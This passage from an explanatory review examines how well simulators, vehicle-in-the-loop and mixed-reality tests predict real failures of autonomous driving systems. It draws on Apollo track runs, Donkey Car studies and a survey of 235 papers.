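The simulated failures reproduced in 5 of 8 runs, including one where the car hit the dummy. This is strong evidence that the simulator can find real failures, but much weaker evidence about how many it misses, because the researchers selected the safe versions by hand and placed three of them close to known failures.

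The one missed failure also shows that a single run per scenario is not enough. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, the second-widest margin of the seven versions. On the track, it came within 1.94 m in one run and stayed more than 5.7 m away in the other two.

Some of this variation came from the track equipment, since a person had to start the dummy when a countdown ended. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues put the measured timings of four track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five times. On average, the simulated trajectories still differed from the real trajectory 3.5 to 6.4 times as much as they differed from each other. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one.

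In replays of the logs, four of the six unsafe runs appeared to come from planning errors in which the car switched between yielding and overtaking. Of the other two, one appeared to come from wrongly predicting where the pedestrian would walk and one from failing to detect the pedestrian. Apollo detected the pedestrian by lidar, so the experiment provides no evidence about camera images. The experiment took about eight people half a day to set up and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

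### Four ways of testing the same small car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared real driving with three substitutes that replace different parts of it. The study used a Donkey Car (a small radio-controlled car with a camera and a depth sensor) and a simulated copy of the car.

| Method | Movement of the car | Input to the driving system |
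|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Simulated | Simulated sensor data |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated sensor data for the car's tracked position |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real sensor data with simulated objects added |
| Real driving | Real | Real sensor data |

Two driving systems had to follow a track and avoid obstacles. One was DAVE-2, the steering predictor from several earlier experiments, which the researchers trained on 50 real laps. The other was a modular system that found obstacles with the depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

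The easy scenario had two obstacles on straight stretches. The hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third scenario used a different track in a larger, more cluttered room. The table shows the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and scenario | Real driving | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
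| DAVE-2, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

None of the five failures in software simulation occurred on the real car, and the simulation missed all seven real failures. For DAVE-2 alone, the simulation gave false alarms in one room and missed failures in the other, so a tester could not have corrected the simulator by making it uniformly stricter or more lenient.

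Mixed reality had the same number of failures as real driving in all six rows. Its paths were also closer to the real ones, as measured by the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two paths when both are followed from start to finish. For DAVE-2 in the hard scenario, the distance from the real path was 3.25 m in software simulation, 3.55 m with the vehicle in the loop and 0.30 m in mixed reality.

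The 29 real runs repeat only six combinations of system and scenario, so they are far from 29 independent tests. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 22% to 78%, so the difference between two failures in eight with the vehicle in the loop and four in eight on the real track could be chance. The large reversals for DAVE-2 are harder to attribute to chance, because every run in those rows gave the same result.

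### The perception gap and the actuation gap

Tests in simulation and on a physical vehicle can reach different verdicts because of two gaps. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The actuation gap is the difference between how the simulated and real vehicles respond to the same steering, throttle and braking commands. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removes most of the actuation gap because a real car carries out the commands. Mixed reality also narrows the perception gap.

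To isolate the perception gap in the hard scenario, the researchers bypassed the modular system's depth sensor and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs without a failure, up from four, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The real car's earlier failures had therefore come from late or faulty detection, which the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden.

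The actuation gap was also substantial. In left turns, the real car drove circles with an average radius of 1.79 m, while the simulated car's circles were 0.81 m tighter under the same commands. After travelling one metre along these arcs, the real car would have moved 27 cm to the side and the simulated one 47 cm:

sideways movement = r × (1 − cos(s / r))

where r is the radius and s is the distance travelled. A simulated car could clear an obstacle by 20 cm that the real car would only just miss.

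Better images would not change the turning radius of either the simulated or the physical car. Even if a GAN or diffusion model turned every simulated frame into a perfect photograph, and DAVE-2 output the same steering command as on the real track, the simulated car would still turn too tightly. The next frame would show the track from the wrong position. This matters for any claim about collisions or staying in the lane, but not for an object detector tested on its own, because nothing moves in response to its output.

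Putting a real car in the loop almost eliminated the errors in turning and path following, but it made the braking error larger. The braking distance was about 2 cm too short in simulation and about 5 cm too long with the real car in the loop.

Lambertenghi and colleagues concluded that the perception gap changed their systems' behaviour more than the actuation gap did. The results support this for their car, since making the movement real changed the verdicts far less than making the sensor data real. But this does not show that generated images would work as well as mixed reality. Most of each mixed-reality image is unaltered camera footage of the real room, with only the obstacles drawn in, whereas a GAN redraws the whole frame.

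### "Mind the Gap!"

An earlier comparison used many more test conditions on a single track. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch on a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car and in a simulated copy of its 11 m indoor track. All three models had completed 50 laps without leaving the track in both settings, so the researchers made the task harder by altering the camera images while the car drove.

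The comparison used 19 kinds of alteration, including blur, noise, changes in brightness, and artificial fog, frost, snow and rain, each at five strengths. With three models and two settings, this took 570 one-lap runs. Another 72 runs used adversarial patterns, which are small changes calculated to mislead a particular network. Each run received a severity score from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track in the first section and not recovering.

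| Comparison of severity | Ordinary alterations (285 pairs) | Adversarial patterns (36 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both settings | 165 (58%) | 20 (56%) |
| Worse in simulation | 44 (15%) | 16 (44%) |
| Worse on the physical car | 76 (27%) | 0 |

Under ordinary alterations, the simulator overestimated the models' performance more often than it underestimated it. All its errors under adversarial patterns were underestimates. Chauffeur, for instance, failed 8 of 12 adversarial runs in simulation and none on the car. The researchers suggest that noise in real camera images disrupts the calculated patterns.

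The overall failure rates with ordinary alterations were close, at 69% in simulation and 72% on the car, but individual runs disagreed. Of 86 simulated passes that the researchers followed up, 25 (29%) failed on the car. A simulated pass was still useful evidence, because it lowered the chance of a physical failure from 72% to 29%. In the earlier comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests, an open-loop pass barely changed the odds of a closed-loop failure.

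Part of the agreement was probably easy to achieve, because the strongest alterations would make these networks fail in any setting. Artificial weather caused failures in 56 of 60 simulated runs and 53 of 60 physical ones. The results also don't show that artificial fog predicts the effect of real fog, because the physical car drove indoors and software added the same kind of fog to its images as in the simulator.

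The two verdicts in each pair also come from different networks of the same design, one trained on simulated laps and the other on real ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the training. In the 2025 experiment, a single DAVE-2 trained on real images drove in every setting. This avoids the difference in training but makes the simulated images unfamiliar to the network, which may explain the false alarms.

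Stocco and colleagues also tested a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the car. They measured each model's uncertainty by switching off random neurons, as ORBIT does, and repeated only the passes with above-median uncertainty. This selected 42 of the 86 passes and found 21 of the 25 physical failures. The paper describes the four missed failures as about 5% of the runs, but they are 16% of the physical failures.

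Using a GAN to help measure the results was more successful. The physical car could not record its distance from the centre of the track, so the researchers used CycleGAN to make simulator images with known positions look real. They then trained a network on these images to estimate the car's position. On 6,638 real images labelled by hand, the network's average error was 2.3 cm, or about 4% of the track's width. This check against real measurements is good evidence that the generated images kept the shape of this one track.

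### Whether a scale model can stand in for a car

Both Donkey Car studies involve real cameras, motors and delays, but their results apply directly only to small cars on indoor tracks, with no sunlight, rain or traffic. The studies also share a platform and a senior researcher, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Speed does not scale in a simple way either. The car in *Mind the Gap!* drove at up to 1.4 m/s. Relative to its size, that is as fast as a full-size car at about 80 km/h. But braking distance grows with the square of speed:

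braking distance = v² / (2 × μ × g)

where v is the speed, μ is the grip between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a grip of 0.7, the model stops in 0.14 m, equivalent to 2.3 m at full scale. A real car at 80 km/h needs about 37 m. A late reaction that does no harm on the indoor track could therefore cause a crash on a road.

The studies show that a carefully matched simulator can give the wrong verdict in either direction, and that sensor data can be the cause. Their percentages should not be applied to full-size vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that a scaled-down car may not capture effects such as suspension and mass distribution. They expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

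### What 235 studies compared

In their October 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications since 2018 and found 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests.

| Feature | Studies |
|---|---|
| Direct or matched comparison of simulation and reality | 132 |
| Full-size vehicle among the equipment | 76 |
| Small-scale vehicle or robot among the equipment | 9 |
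| Reference with a real scene, real sensing and real control | 55 |
| At least two kinds of outcome measured | 61 |
| At least three kinds | 9 |
| All four kinds | 3 |
| GANs used to reduce the gap | 12 |
| Diffusion models used to reduce the gap | 14 |

Many of the 132 direct comparisons are of sensor readings or detection scores instead of pass and fail verdicts, which makes the total less reassuring. Of the 55 studies with a fully real reference, 50 included physical experiments and five relied on recordings.

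A study can measure more than one of the four kinds of outcome, which range from sensor data to safety events, without showing that one caused another. For example, it might report better images and fewer crashes but not test whether the better images reduced crashes. The survey could not determine how many studies had traced a change in verdict to a difference in the images.

The survey concludes that reducing a visible difference between simulation and reality is not enough to make a test credible. More realistic images can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse a verdict when the car is close to its braking limit. Neither an improvement over an older simulator nor the label "digital twin" shows that the remaining difference is acceptable. The researchers ask for public collections of paired simulated and physical runs, with the full agreement table and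 separate results for scenarios close to the pass mark.

According to the survey, Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already checks some of its virtual tests with physical ones, but lets the simulated car perceive its surroundings perfectly. A good result in those virtual tests is therefore not evidence that the car's cameras work well.

The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English, so it leaves out comparisons that companies kept private. About 80% of the studies it includes released no code or data, which makes their agreement hard for outsiders to check.

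### What an evaluator can do without a vehicle

An evaluator who can't run a vehicle can limit the claim to what the test measured. They can report that the detector found fewer pedestrians in the generated night images than in the original day images, but they would need a vehicle to support the claim that the car is unsafe at night. To choose between two versions of a detector, the evaluator only needs evidence that the version that does better on generated images also does better on real ones.

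Real recordings of the target condition can show whether a result on generated images also holds on real ones. For example, the evaluator should set aside several drives in real snow before anyone trains the generator or the driving model, and should not use them to choose a filter threshold. If generated snow lowers a detector's recall for cars from 90% to 70%, the evaluator can check whether recall falls by a similar amount between real clear drives and real snowy drives with similar traffic. Agreement would support a claim about detecting cars in snow, but not about braking.

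Testing in a second simulator is another partial check. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines the results of two simulators, called digital siblings, to predict failures in a third that copies a physical scale car. It also trains CycleGANs on 5,000 photographs from the car's track to make the simulated images look more real. The researchers chose among saved versions of these generators by eye, and took the lane-keeping model's ability to drive on the translated images as indirect evidence that the translation had preserved the necessary features. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with a physical vehicle. Both simulators may assume too much grip or leave out the same sensor noise.

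If a developer says that its simulator matches the road, the evaluator can ask for the agreement table and how the developer chose the scenarios, how many of the tests passed in simulation it repeated on the vehicle, and how many times it ran each one. The evaluator should also ask which versions of the driving model and simulator the developer used, since retraining the model or replacing a sensor model can change which errors matter.
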